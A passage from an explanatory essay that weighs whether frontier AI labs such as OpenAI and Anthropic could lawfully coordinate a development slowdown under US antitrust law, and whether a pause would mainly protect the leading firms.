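By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and was using a stronger model internally, so any pause had not delayed it for long. Anthropic's data, published with Kaplan's reply, also shows no sign of a slowdown. It includes three unreleased models from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November model is a significant jump beyond Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

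This evidence is incomplete because nobody knows how fast either company would have gone without its new caution. Anthropic may be holding back strong models for safety testing, or it may be using them to build their successors. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to do what it thought was right. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also thinks Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example from the frontier leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices.

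### Could they legally agree?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by weighing the harms to competition against the benefits. A company convicted of a criminal violation can face a fine of $100 million or more, and the executives responsible can go to prison for up to ten years. Injured customers can also sue for three times their losses.

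A company can pause on its own without breaking antitrust law. Companies can generally share safety research too, and a 1984 law keeps courts from automatically ruling joint research ventures illegal. An agreement to delay new models or stop training them is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. A court might treat the agreement as a limit on output and automatically rule it illegal, or it might examine the agreement's purpose and effects first.

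Agreeing to slow down for safety reasons may not protect the firms from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that antitrust law does not allow the defense that competition is itself harmful. AI companies that agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

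Antitrust authorities have also pursued carmakers over agreements to slow down a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled by promising to stop. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Unlike those agreements, which made cars dirtier, a pause might make AI safer, but in both cases the authorities objected to competitors jointly deciding how fast to improve a product.

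This may be why Pachocki, by Kaplan's account, suggested that labs "individually" adopt common limits. Companies can legally watch each other and act alike as long as they don't agree to do so. But a court could infer an agreement if executives discussed the limits privately beforehand. The pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which each firm only reacts to what the other does, would be easier to defend than a signed pact.

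Only Congress can reliably remove the antitrust risk. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' approval does not legalize a conspiracy that Congress has not authorized, so the White House's support for the Accord would not protect a secret pact on speed. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to sue, but customers still could. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's help. Companies can legally lobby together, though, for a law that slows them all down.

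Without a rival state, an antitrust exemption for an agreement to slow down would be harder to justify in one way and easier in another. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives the companies a defense against antitrust claims, but only if he finds a possible threat to national defense. Without a rival state, he would have to base that finding on the danger from AI itself. But Congress could no longer refuse a broader exemption on the grounds that it would put China ahead.

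### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

When Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option of a pause, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called it "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in. That revenue would continue while the competition stood still. Fudenberg and Koh cite a related warning from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Horowitz's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups and so has its own interest in the matter.

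The economics partly support these critics. In the two-firm example where customers switch readily, an agreement not to upgrade would raise each firm's profit from 6 to 10 even if AI posed no danger. The firms' willingness to sign one is therefore poor evidence that the danger is real. Rules can also favor large companies by accident. Safety tests and resident evaluators cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one, but take up a much larger share of the small developer's revenue.

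Whether a limit protects the leaders depends on where it applies. A limit on the most capable models stops the leaders first and lets everyone else catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, the leader waits while the follower develops at full speed, and the leader's advantage disappears. Zhang and colleagues estimate that closed developers that stood still would lose about 41 percent of their share within a year. Anthropic would still owe its cloud suppliers for compute, so a pause of this kind would be unlikely to benefit its shareholders.

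Freezing every firm at its present level, by contrast, would preserve the leaders' advantage for as long as the freeze lasted, and customers would be worse off for the lack of competition. Critics have good reason to check the details of any proposal for this effect, including OpenAI's, which doesn't yet specify where its first limit would be.

Gan describes a way to slow the race by removing the leaders' advantage. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and any danger from one lab's research would affect all of them fully. The labs would then choose the coordinated pace on their own. In practice, open releases come late and omit much, and Gan notes that they also reach foreign rivals. Governments would have less reason to object to publication if those rivals were ordinary competitors rather than a threat to national security. But the leading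 companies would still have a very strong reason to object, because they would be giving away the advantage that their investors have paid for.
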